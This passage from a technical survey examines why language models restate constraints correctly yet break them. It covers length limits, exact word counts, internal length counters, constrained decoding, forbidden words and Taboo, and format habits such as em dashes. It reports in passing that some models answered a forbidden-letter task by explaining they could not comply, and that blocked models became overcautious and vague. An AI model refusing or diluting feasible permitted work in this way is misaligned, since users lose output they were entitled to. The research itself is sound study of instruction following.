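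Length can't fully explain why models restate constraints correctly but break them. DriftBench's restatements were far longer than 20 tokens, and the models still got nearly all of them right, so copying must also be less error-prone per token than composing.

### How well models keep to a length

A maximum is the easiest length rule to follow, because a model that stays far below the limit doesn't need to count well. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, added a maximum to 802 everyday requests. They set each limit to the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given to the same request with no limit, so they knew a good answer could fit.

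GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limit 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct only 7.0%. When the request didn't mention the limit, 77.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers exceeded it, and its answers averaged 277 words. Stating the limit brought the average down to 187 words, but many answers were still too long. Llama probably did so well because it cut its answers by more than half, from 303 words to 145, and not because it counts words better.

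Yuan and colleagues then trained models on pairs of answers in which the better answer was marked as worse if it was over the length limit. A Llama 2 model with ordinary preference training broke 65.8% of the limits, and the same model trained with these pairs added broke 7.1%. Both versions generated text the same way, one token at a time, so most of the violations must have come from what the training had rewarded.

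Exact and very long targets are harder. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on 10,800 prompts. These were built from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task was combined with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of rule: "equal to", "at most" and "at least".

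The benchmark gives partial credit. Let *D* be the relative deviation, (actual length − target) / target. For exact targets, a text scores 100 × e^(5*D*) if it is too short and 100 × e^(−2*D*) if it is too long. Overlong texts lose fewer points because a user can trim a long text more easily than extend a short one. A text that is 10% short scores 61, and one that is 10% long scores 82. The table shows average scores over all ten lengths.

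| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

The high scores for "at most" limits are weak evidence of control, since a 16-word answer meets all of them. Scores for exact targets depended heavily on the target length. Up to 128 words, o3-mini stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, Gemini's score fell from 81 to 37. From 4,096 words upwards, no model consistently scored above 40, which is the score of a text about 18% too short.

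Many failures on long outputs look like one large error, such as stopping a story after a third of the requested length, rather than an accumulation of small slips. When 8,192 words were requested, more than 10% of outputs on average came from what the paper calls lazy strategies, such as refusing the task or ending the text early. Training models to write at length seems to help. Two LongWriter models trained this way scored 22 and 32 points higher at 8,192 words than the models they were built from.

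These models are now old, and results on current ones are more uneven. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to write military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words, and cut off anything beyond that before grading. Claude Opus 5 hit the limit in 27 of 30 briefs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, while GPT-6 Astra hit it in none of 50.

The benchmark wasn't designed to test length, and its task encourages long briefs. Each brief had to cover twelve steps of analysis, and when the researchers removed the limit, longer briefs tended to score higher. The counts also don't show how far over the limit the briefs went. Still, GPT-6 Astra came fifth of the twenty on content, so a model could keep to the limit and write a competitive brief.

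Exact counts remain difficult even for very short answers. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to answer 100 simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied only the wording of the rule. The main analysis leaves out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a recording fault.

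| Wording of the rule | Eleven models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% | 82.3% | 62.7% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% | 79.0% | 43.0% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the plain wording scored almost the same as before (49.2%). GPT-5.5 answered with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft and count first.

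Negative phrasing is only part of the problem. In a test with nine of the models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when a positive sentence put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). Phrasing wouldn't affect the ideal writer, because the same constraint has the same chance of being satisfied after any given token. The models' approximation of that chance evidently depends on the phrasing.

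Some of these failures may be misreadings, however. Five people agreed almost unanimously that the wordings meant the same thing, but Zhan and colleagues did not have the models restate them. When asked for a five-word answer about gold, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." under the plain wording, but only "Au" under "Use no word count except 5". That looks more like a misreading of the rule than a counting error.

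With the plain wording, the answers missed the target by only 0.71 words on average, so a range is much easier to meet than an exact count. Six of the models stayed within a range of 8 to 12 words 89.4% of the time but hit exact targets only 47% of the time. A range is the better request for a user who doesn't need an exact number.

### Is there a counter inside the model?

A model might miss a requested length because it lacks an accurate count of what it has written, or because it has one and doesn't use it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the first possibility by having models add a word count to the end of their texts. Models tended to report too few words when they overshot a short target and too many when they fell short of a long one. In both cases, the reported count was closer to the requested length than the actual count was. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when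 the text had a different length, in effect restating the constraint instead of counting, much as DriftBench's models marked their checklists "Yes".

The same researchers found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, its working text contained drafts, word-by-word counts and revisions. This helped somewhat with short length targets but failed for long ones.

A model that misreports the length of its text could still track that length internally. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for tracking length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They studied text with lines of a fixed maximum width, as in old emails and printed code. To continue the text correctly, the model has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. It isn't given the width, so it has to infer it from earlier lines,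 and by the third line it usually breaks in the right places.

The mechanism has several stages:

- Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line contains. Each roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for long or short tokens. Different heads cover different distances, and their outputs add up to the count.
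- The model stores this count as a point on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of the residual stream. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing a separate dimension for each of 150 values.
- Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key vectors match best when the count is slightly below the width, so they respond as the line fills up. Several heads respond at different distances from the edge, and together they give the number of characters left.
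- Later layers compare the space left with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a line break.

Experiments on the model's internal state confirm that it uses this count. When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model became worse mainly at predicting line breaks. Replacing the stored count with that of a longer or shorter line changed whether the model predicted a break. The researchers could also disrupt the prediction by changing the input text. When they inserted "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended less to the last line break.

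So at least one language model has an approximate counter that directly affects what it writes. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, recovered the count after the first layer with a typical error of about five characters. The model represents the count less precisely as the line gets longer.

Breaking lines at a fixed width is still very different from keeping an essay to a word limit. The model's counter covers up to 150 characters and restarts at every line break, and the model learned it from the many wrapped texts in its training data. Line breaking also needs hardly any foresight, because it depends only on whether the next word fits. To end an essay at 500 words, a model has to track thousands of characters and begin its conclusion several sentences ahead. Gurnee and colleagues did not study that task. Even for line breaks, Claude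 3.5 Haiku seems to use a shortcut. Ideally, it would shift probability to the line break from every word that is too long to fit, but it appears to account mainly for the one word it was going to write.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with openly available models, finds that models vary in how well they place line breaks and that size alone does not explain the differences.

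In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models to count the words in a given text, then tested whether the models had become better at writing to a requested length. Their scores on LIFEBench barely changed, with Qwen2.5-3B going from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. When the researchers then rewarded models for hitting the requested length, those that had first learned to count scored 3.9 points higher on average than those that had not. Counting seems to help a model follow a length rule, but the model also has to learn to act on the count.

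The same researchers used probes on Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state. At the last token of the answer, the probes worked from the second layer on. At the first token, they worked only from about the tenth layer. The researchers interpret the first-token result as evidence that the model plans the length of the whole text. A simpler explanation is that the probe may be detecting the requested length, which is in the prompt and tends to be near the actual length. In that case, the result would show only that the model has the constraint available, which a restatement test also shows.

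### Forcing a text to comply

If a model approximates the second factor badly, a program can partly compensate by ruling out certain tokens at each step before one is chosen. This is called constrained decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method. A grammar defines which strings are valid, for example as JSON, a common format for structured data. A parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could come next in a valid string. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking), rescales the rest and samples as usual. For example, after a field name and a colon, JSON allows a quotation mark or a digit but not a closing brace.

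If the parser is correct and the text runs to its end, masking guarantees valid output, which an instruction can't do. In a side test by Zhan and colleagues, six models were told in plain words to output only a JSON object with certain fields. They did so 13.1% of the time, and when they failed, it was usually because the output didn't parse. Masking would have prevented that failure, but it would not have made the contents of the fields correct, and it can't complete an object if the model reaches its output limit before the closing brace.

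Masking also has a drawback. Where the formula for the ideal writer uses the probability that the text will comply, masking uses 1 if some valid ending still exists and 0 if none does. *GrammarRL* (2026) also notes that masking guarantees validity but decides each step locally. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) therefore treats the masked distribution and the ideal one as different targets.

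Özgü and colleagues show how far masking can move a model's output from the ideal distribution. In their example, a model writes strings of five binary digits, and 0 and 1 are equally likely at each position. The grammar allows 00000 and every string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. All 17 have the same probability under the model, so each should appear one time in 17. The mask removes only digits that cannot lead to a valid string, so it allows both 0 and 1 at the first position. The model starts with 0 half of the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. As a result, 00000 appears half of the time instead of one time in 17.

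*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that the masked and ideal distributions agree at a given step only if all allowed tokens have the same chance of leading to a valid text. Let Γ be the highest of these chances divided by the lowest. The paper shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most log Γ. For the binary strings, a first digit of 1 always leads to a valid string and a first digit of 0 does so one time in 16, so Γ is 16. The bound is about 2.8, and the actual divergence is about 0.75.

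This helps explain why masking works well for syntax. Inside a JSON string, a model that has learned the format will probably close the quotation marks and braces whichever word it writes next. The possible next words are therefore about equally likely to lead to valid JSON, so the mask changes little.

Under a length limit, some openings can be far more likely than others to lead to a text that finishes in time. A program can easily enforce "at most 50 words" by masking every token except the end token after the fiftieth word. Before that point, the mask permits everything, including "There are seven reasons". The text then stops at word 50, probably in the middle of the second reason, so it complies with the limit but no user would want it. Preventing that opening requires an estimate of how the text is likely to continue, which the mask does not include.

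Özgü and colleagues tried to supply that estimate from outside the model. They collected 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, recorded which were valid, and trained a small model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. When they multiplied the masked probabilities by these predictions, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the ideal one on average, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking alone.

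*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) goes beyond grammars with Ctrl-G, a system that trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. Because the hidden Markov model is simple, a program can calculate how likely its text is to satisfy a rule later on, and Ctrl-G uses this calculation to guide the language model. Ctrl-G accepts any rule that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. Counting words up to a fixed limit is such a rule. With this guidance, a model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under logical constraints.

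That result is good evidence for the decoding account, because the system left the language model unchanged and added only an estimate of future compliance. It doesn't prove that a poor estimate causes most violations in ordinary use, where a model may also misread a rule or tend to write too much.

These methods can't enforce rules about meaning. A program can tell from half a JSON object what may follow, but almost any half-written letter can still turn out polite, so a mask for politeness would have to allow nearly every token until the letter was finished.

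## Forbidden words

Following a ban on a word takes much less planning than following a word limit, but it poses another difficulty because the user usually has to name the word. "Do not say Paris" puts "Paris" into the prompt, where the attention heads that copy text can pick it up, so the instruction might make the word more likely. This priming account of why models say forbidden words borrows from psychology, where experiments suggest that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more.

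The rival account, weak suppression, is that the instruction lowers the word's probability, but not by enough. If "Paris" has a 95% chance of being the next word, a ban can lower that chance a lot and still leave "Paris" as the most likely answer. If priming causes most failures, describing the word instead of naming it ("don't name the city") should help. If weak suppression causes them, naming the word does no harm, but bans on the most obvious answer are still likely to fail.

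### The obvious answer is the hardest to ban

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared the two accounts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test set has 2,500 fill-in-the-blank questions, each with one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". The questions are split equally among idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal sentences. Rana kept a question only if a judge model that had not seen the intended answer gave the same word. Rana then asked Qwen to answer each question in one word, with and without an instruction not to use the natural answer.

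The study's central measure is the baseline probability P₀, which is how likely the model is to give the forbidden word when nobody has forbidden it:

P₀ = Σᵥ p(*v*) × p(end | *v*)

Here *v* ranges over the ways to write the word (upper or lower case, with or without a leading space), and p(end | *v*) is the probability that the word ends after *v*, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". Rana sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban in place, 40,000 in all.

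| Baseline probability | Questions | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

For a word with a baseline probability of 0.95, the expression in brackets is about −0.33, and σ(−0.33) is about 42%. The ban more than halves the word's probability, but about two in five answers still contain it.

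The curve describes averages, and violation rates vary widely among questions with the same baseline. For words with a baseline below about 6%, the curve predicts more violations with the ban than without it. That would fit the priming account, but such a simple curve is weak evidence at the low end of its range.

### What the ban does inside the model

Rana split the questions by whether Qwen, always choosing the most likely token, answered with the forbidden word. It did so on 624 questions (failures) and avoided the word on 1,876 (successes). Among questions with a baseline of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes but only 0.19 in the failures.

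The logit lens shows where in the network high-baseline failures and successes diverge. It takes the model's last step, which turns the residual stream into token probabilities, and applies it after each earlier layer to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word has a probability near zero, with or without the ban. From layer 22, the probability rises. In high-baseline failures, it ends at 0.94 without the ban and 0.86 with it. In high-baseline successes, it ends at 0.93 without the ban. With the ban, it still rises at first, peaking around layer 25, and then falls to 0.22.

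Rana next used direct logit attribution to find out which parts of the layers do this. Every part of every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a word's final logit is very nearly a sum of separate contributions that can each be measured. At layer 27, for high-baseline questions under the ban, the feed-forward part adds 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracts 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the contributions are almost the same in both groups. The feed-forward layers thus raise the obvious word's logit in every case, but the ban reduces this effect more in successes than in failures. A difference of 2.7 in one logit, with all others equal, multiplies the odds of the word by about fifteen.

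These are still correlations. Activation patching tests for causes by copying activations from one run into another. Rana ran the prompt with the ban, replaced the residual stream at the answer position after one layer with its value from the run without the ban, and then ran the remaining layers. Up to layer 17, the swap changed nothing, because later layers could still read the ban from the prompt. In successful runs, swapping after any of layers 18 to 25 raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07, while swapping after layer 26 raised it by 0.24 and after layer 27 by 0.38.

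The layer 27 result is true by construction, because no layer comes afterwards, so the patched run reproduces the answer the model gives without the ban. The small effect of a swap after layer 25 is more informative, because it implies that the last two layers do most of the suppressing.

In failures, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 after layer 24, so the ban had made the word more likely by that point. This looks like priming. But Rana drew the patched failures evenly from the five baseline ranges, whereas 70% of all failures have a baseline of at least 0.8. The sample therefore overrepresents less obvious words, for which the ban is more likely to backfire.

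### How much of this is priming?

The study's best test of priming is how often the ban raised the forbidden word's probability, which happened in 27.2% of the failures. In another 39.9%, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the model still produced the word. In the remaining 32.9%, the probability barely fell. Weak suppression therefore describes most failures better than priming does.

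The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes. These rates imply that it did so on about 410 questions. The model failed on 41% of those questions and 22% of the rest. The model is more likely to use a banned word when the word's probability rises, but nearly three quarters of the failures happened without a rise.

Even 27.2% may be too high, because it includes rises of any size, and processing the same prompt in a different batch moved Qwen's probabilities by a median of 0.003. Rana's definition of failure also nearly guarantees a rise among failures with a baseline below 0.2, since such a word can hardly become the most likely answer unless its probability rises. Rana accepts that part of the gap between the groups comes from this definition, but not that the definition explains why the ban raises the probability at low baselines. The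 study also doesn't test a ban on an unrelated word, so some of the rises may come from adding any sentence to the prompt, not from naming the word.

However, a net fall in the count can hide priming, because naming the word could raise its probability while the ban lowers it by more.

When Qwen produced its answer, it attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. In the original version of the paper, Rana did not measure how common the failure signatures were among successes. Rana did so in the corrected version and now concludes that this attention pattern can't be the cause of the failures.

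Earlier work on a different model suggests why attention to the forbidden word is not a warning sign. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama-2 chat models to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with one word. They forbade either the right answer ("California") or a wrong one ("Florida"). Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one. Both prompts contained a ban, so the drop came from naming the right answer in it.

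Wang and colleagues split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components and found that about 35 of them, including 28 attention heads, could produce the whole effect. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with under 1% for the other heads. They tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to, so attending to the forbidden word is part of how Llama-2 avoids it.

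This mechanism can suppress words that the prompt doesn't forbid. In one test, the prompt forbade only the irrelevant word "floor" but described the assistant as being "from California". The suppressing heads attended to "California" anyway, and the probability of "California", the correct answer, fell from 96.3% to 17.7%.

A ban that cuts a word's odds a thousandfold can still be too weak. A word with a probability of 99.9% has odds of 999 to 1, and dividing those by a thousand leaves roughly even odds, so the model would still produce the word about half the time.

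### Distracting text after the ban

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for priming. The researchers used a program to generate 5,000 prompts that set a topic, ban a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the banned word is "sheep" and the extra text is about cows and pigs. The researchers measured how likely the banned word was after the extra text in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They report that models become more likely to say a word after being told not to mention it, an effect they call ironic rebound. The effect was strongest when the extra text stayed on the topic and weakest when it repeated earlier parts of the prompt.

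The result depends on an unusual baseline. For each length of extra text, the rebound score is

log₂ p(word | this length) − average log₂ p(word | the longest texts)

A positive score means that the banned word is more likely soon after the ban than after the longest texts. But a word is often more likely soon after a prompt mentions it than long after, whether or not the prompt bans it. Mann and colleagues also had matching prompts without the ban, but their main rebound scores don't use them. A prompt that mentions sheep without banning the word would have been an even better comparison.

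According to the paper's abstract, rebound gets stronger as distractors get longer, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and type of text, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths. We would expect this if the influence of a recently mentioned word simply faded.

The scores are also in bits, so a rise of five bits means the word became 32 times as likely. If its probability was one in a million, it is now about one in 30,000, and the model would still almost never write it. The study did not have the models write answers. At least five of the nine are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so their failure to obey is weak evidence about chat assistants. The newest model, gpt-oss-20b, showed little or no rebound.

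A separate experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives better evidence that priming and suppression can coexist. Disabling attention heads one at a time showed that about 27% of them raised the banned word's probability and 30% lowered it, while the rest made little difference. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, rather than the last few as in Qwen. The methods differ, so this doesn't contradict Rana's result, but it suggests that layers 22 to 27 may not have a counterpart in every model.

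### Forbidden words in the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player gets a partner to guess a word by describing it without using any of the words on a forbidden list. This is a hard test of a ban because the forbidden words are the ones players would most naturally use. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards, with and without the list of forbidden words. In the table below, a description is valid if it avoids the forbidden words and any words with the same root, and doesn't give away the answer.

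| Model | Used a forbidden word, no ban | Used a forbidden word, with ban | Valid, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 52.1% | 2.6% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% | 97.4% |

Naming the forbidden words made Gemma twenty times less likely to use one. Any priming from seeing them must have been much weaker than the suppression, even in a model with only 4 billion parameters. Human players were also imperfect by the standard that rules out related words too, complying in 82.1% of their spontaneous descriptions and 97.5% of those they had time to think about.

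Reasoning seems to help a great deal, but in the reasoning runs the researchers also used a setting that penalises repeated tokens. In common software, such a penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so it alone may have made the forbidden words less likely.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the words without naming them in the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find a feature for each forbidden word. They steered Gemma away from those features as it wrote. Gemma still used a forbidden word in 31.4% of descriptions, and 45% of the descriptions that people tried to guess from switched into another language. Steering is a crude intervention, so this is not a fair test of Rana's advice to avoid naming the word, and a well-phrased ban might do better. None of these studies compares "do not say Paris"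 with "do not name the city".

Masking stopped the forbidden words almost completely, but it led the model to give away the answer more often. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did so in 17.5% of descriptions under masking, compared with 3.1% when the prompt simply listed the forbidden words. The prompt had not explicitly told the model to leave out the answer, and it seems to have used that word because the other natural ones were blocked. Even so, people guessed the word from 38.1% of the masked descriptions and only 23.4% of those written with the ban in the prompt alone. The researchers suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and too vague.

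### Most simple bans hold

Models often follow bans better than most other constraints. They did so with the prohibitions in DriftBench, though these mostly ruled out methods, not words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 recent models and found that they avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and most of the time when there were many others.

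*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of a deployed AI companion, describes a similar result outside the laboratory. The companion's instructions forbade poetic language and listed specific words to avoid. The list was in the prompt for its messages but not in the prompt for its private notes about itself. Relative to length, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer in the messages than in the notes, though the ban may not account for the whole difference because the two kinds of text differ in other ways too. Some of the poetic style that the list was supposed to prevent remained in the messages, and users noticed it.

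A high pass rate alone doesn't show that a ban works, because a model that ignores a ban on "xylophone" will usually pass anyway. The Taboo results are more convincing because they include the pass rate without a ban, which was about half.

Rana's much higher failure rates probably come in part from the task. Qwen had to complete sentences like "The capital of France is" with one word, and the ban removed the only good one, so Qwen could only break the ban or give a bad answer. In a longer text, a model can avoid "Paris" by writing "the city on the Seine". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a small model from 2024, and Rana does not claim that the numbers carry over to larger ones.

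Avoiding a forbidden letter is much harder for models than avoiding a forbidden word. Vasileva's models avoided a forbidden letter only 47% of the time when that was the only constraint. Both instructions name what they ban, so naming the banned item can't easily explain the difference. Much of the difference probably comes from how often letters occur. A letter that makes up 4% of English text would normally appear nine or ten times in 50 words. The model also has to know the spelling of every token it considers.

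Positive wording may be safer than a ban when there is an obvious alternative. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that "use X" is easier for models to follow than "do not use Y" when they write code. But the constraints that failed also went against how the models usually write code, and the study did not test whether rewording them as positive steps would help.

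### Breaking a ban by repeating it

A model sometimes breaks a rule against using a word by restating the rule. For example, a response that begins with "Here is a description that doesn't use the word 'Paris'" repeats the rule correctly but contains the forbidden word.

Vasileva's data include 5,267 failures involving forbidden letters. In 4,022 of them, the letter appeared in the text the user had asked for. In 210, the model used the letter while stating the rule, for example by writing "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'". In another 989, it used the letter while explaining that it couldn't do the task. The remaining 46 involved a mix-up between capital and small letters.

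The proportions vary widely between models. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, and 50 of those failures were explanations of why it couldn't comply. Explanations made up 92% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures. Claude 4.7 Opus announced the rule in 46 of its 146 failures. All 996 failures of the two Llama 3.1 models were ordinary slips. A program that only searches for the forbidden letter counts all of these failures alike, so its results don't show that GPT-5.5 almost never used a forbidden letter by accident.

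The count of 210 is approximate. Vasileva searched for typical phrases near the start of each response, so an announcement in unusual words would count as an ordinary slip. The count may also include some responses that announced nothing. Models had to mark their final answer with tags, and when the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any working. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 often left the tags out, and together they account for 76 of the 210 cases. In some of these, the model may have been repeating the rule to itself while working rather than announcing it to the user.

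In these violations, the model uses the forbidden letter or word to talk about the rule, so they have little to do with priming or weak suppression. They should also be easier to prevent, because a user can ask for the text alone, with no introduction or comment, as Candussio and colleagues did in their Taboo prompts.

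## Format rules against habit and example

A ban on "Paris" matters only where the word would fit, but a format rule, such as a ban on bullet points or em dashes, applies throughout an answer and often goes against the way a model normally writes. ChatGPT's em dashes are the best-known case. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to keep writing them even after users told it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the ban now worked if users put it in their custom instructions, the preferences that apply to every conversation. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes him calling this a "small-but-happy win".

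OpenAI itself claimed a little less. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, the company wrote that ChatGPT was "better" at avoiding em dashes when custom instructions explicitly ruled them out. Without such an instruction, ChatGPT still used them. Neither statement gives a failure rate, so the case shows only that the problem was common enough for users to complain about.

The habit probably comes from training. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman has said that his team added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. If so, the training that pleased most users also made it harder for the model to follow the ban when other users set one.

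OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1 contains a similar example. The user writes "Always respond with six words", and the older GPT-5 begins its reply with "Understood". According to Vice, GPT-5 then immediately starts to ignore the rule, while GPT-5.1 keeps to it. OpenAI chose this one conversation to advertise its product, but many users will recognise the pattern.

### How habit and example compete with a rule

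One explanation is that a format rule competes with two other influences on the next token. The first is the model's habit from training, and the second is the pattern already present in the conversation. In a simplified form, at temperature 1, the odds of the habitual token are

p / (1 − p) = exp(*h* + *c* − *r*)

Here *h* is the pull of the habit, *c* the pull of the examples in the conversation, and *r* the pull of the rule. Suppose that at some point in a sentence an em dash has a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 (the numbers are invented). A rule that divides these odds by 100 lowers the probability to about 4%. If earlier answers full of em dashes then multiply the odds by ten, the probability rises to about 29%, although the rule is as strong as before.

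Real influences may not add up so simply, but the account predicts that a model should break the same rule more often when the habit is stronger or the conversation contains more contrary examples, even though the rule stays just as easy to restate.

### When the conversation sets a different example

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) varied the number of contrary examples. In the simplest version of the experiment, a user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question in the conversation. The researchers fill in between 1 and 50 of the assistant's answers themselves, all with "EU". The model then answers the next question, and a program checks whether it follows the instruction or the pattern. Every model went through 420 such conversations for each instruction.

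Five of the instructions asked for a fixed word or sentence. Another eight asked for full responses of a certain kind, such as a Russian translation after earlier answers in French, or JavaScript code after earlier answers in Python. The table shows how often some of the thirteen models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed word or sentence | Full response |
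|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Compliance ranged from 1% to 99% even though any of these models can write "USA", so bad counting or planning can't explain the failures. Llama 3.3 and Hermes-4 have the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain why one almost always followed the instruction and the other almost never did. A single contrary answer reduced compliance with the fixed-output instructions to 50% or less for four models, including GPT-5.2.

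The spread also means that a good score on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a conversation that has gone wrong. GPT-5.2 does very well on IFEval and IFBench. Across the thirteen models, neither IFBench nor GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, correlated significantly with compliance on the fixed outputs. For full responses, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, which narrowly missed significance.

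Resistance to contrary examples doesn't carry over to other kinds of pressure. A model can follow an instruction through 50 contrary answers and still exceed a budget when a user asks for a more ambitious plan. Llama 3.3 resisted contrary examples best, but in DriftBench it had the highest knows-but-violates rate under the Opus judge.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" after a pattern of the opposite statement, it complied 87% of the time. When the statements were swapped, so that it had to write "I hate being helpful" or "The earth is flat", it complied only 6% of the time. The competition account predicts this drop, because in the swapped version both training and the pattern favor the opposite statement. However, the average gap across all models was just 12 percentage points, and several models showed almost none.

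Most models did better with full responses than with fixed phrases. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further tasks. In one, the model classified each question with a single word. In the other, it ignored the question and wrote a few sentences about animals or geography. GPT-5.2 complied 17% of the time on the first task but 79% and 94% on the two versions of the second. Producing varied text therefore seemed to help its compliance more than processing the question did.

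The researchers suggest that a repeated one-word answer is an ideal target for attention heads that copy text verbatim. If they are right, the same mechanism makes both a rule and a bad example easy to repeat. However, they did not examine the models' internals, and Llama 3.3 doesn't fit the explanation. It complied 93% of the time when classifying questions but only 51% and 73% when writing the more varied sentences.

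### Did the models misunderstand what the user wanted?

When a user accepts 50 wrong answers without complaint, it is unclear whether they still want the original instruction followed. They may have changed their mind or made a mistake in the first message. Hermes-4 reasoned this way in one published example. It was told to translate into Russian, but the earlier answers were in French, and it went back and forth in its written reasoning before concluding that the user must have meant French.

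To reduce the ambiguity, Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that some of the assistant's answers would be artificial and that they should still follow the instruction afterwards. Compliance rose in five of the models, including from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B, but fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3 for no obvious reason. The average improvement was only eight points, with a margin of error of more than thirty. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the failures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still complied only 11% of the time after the explanation.

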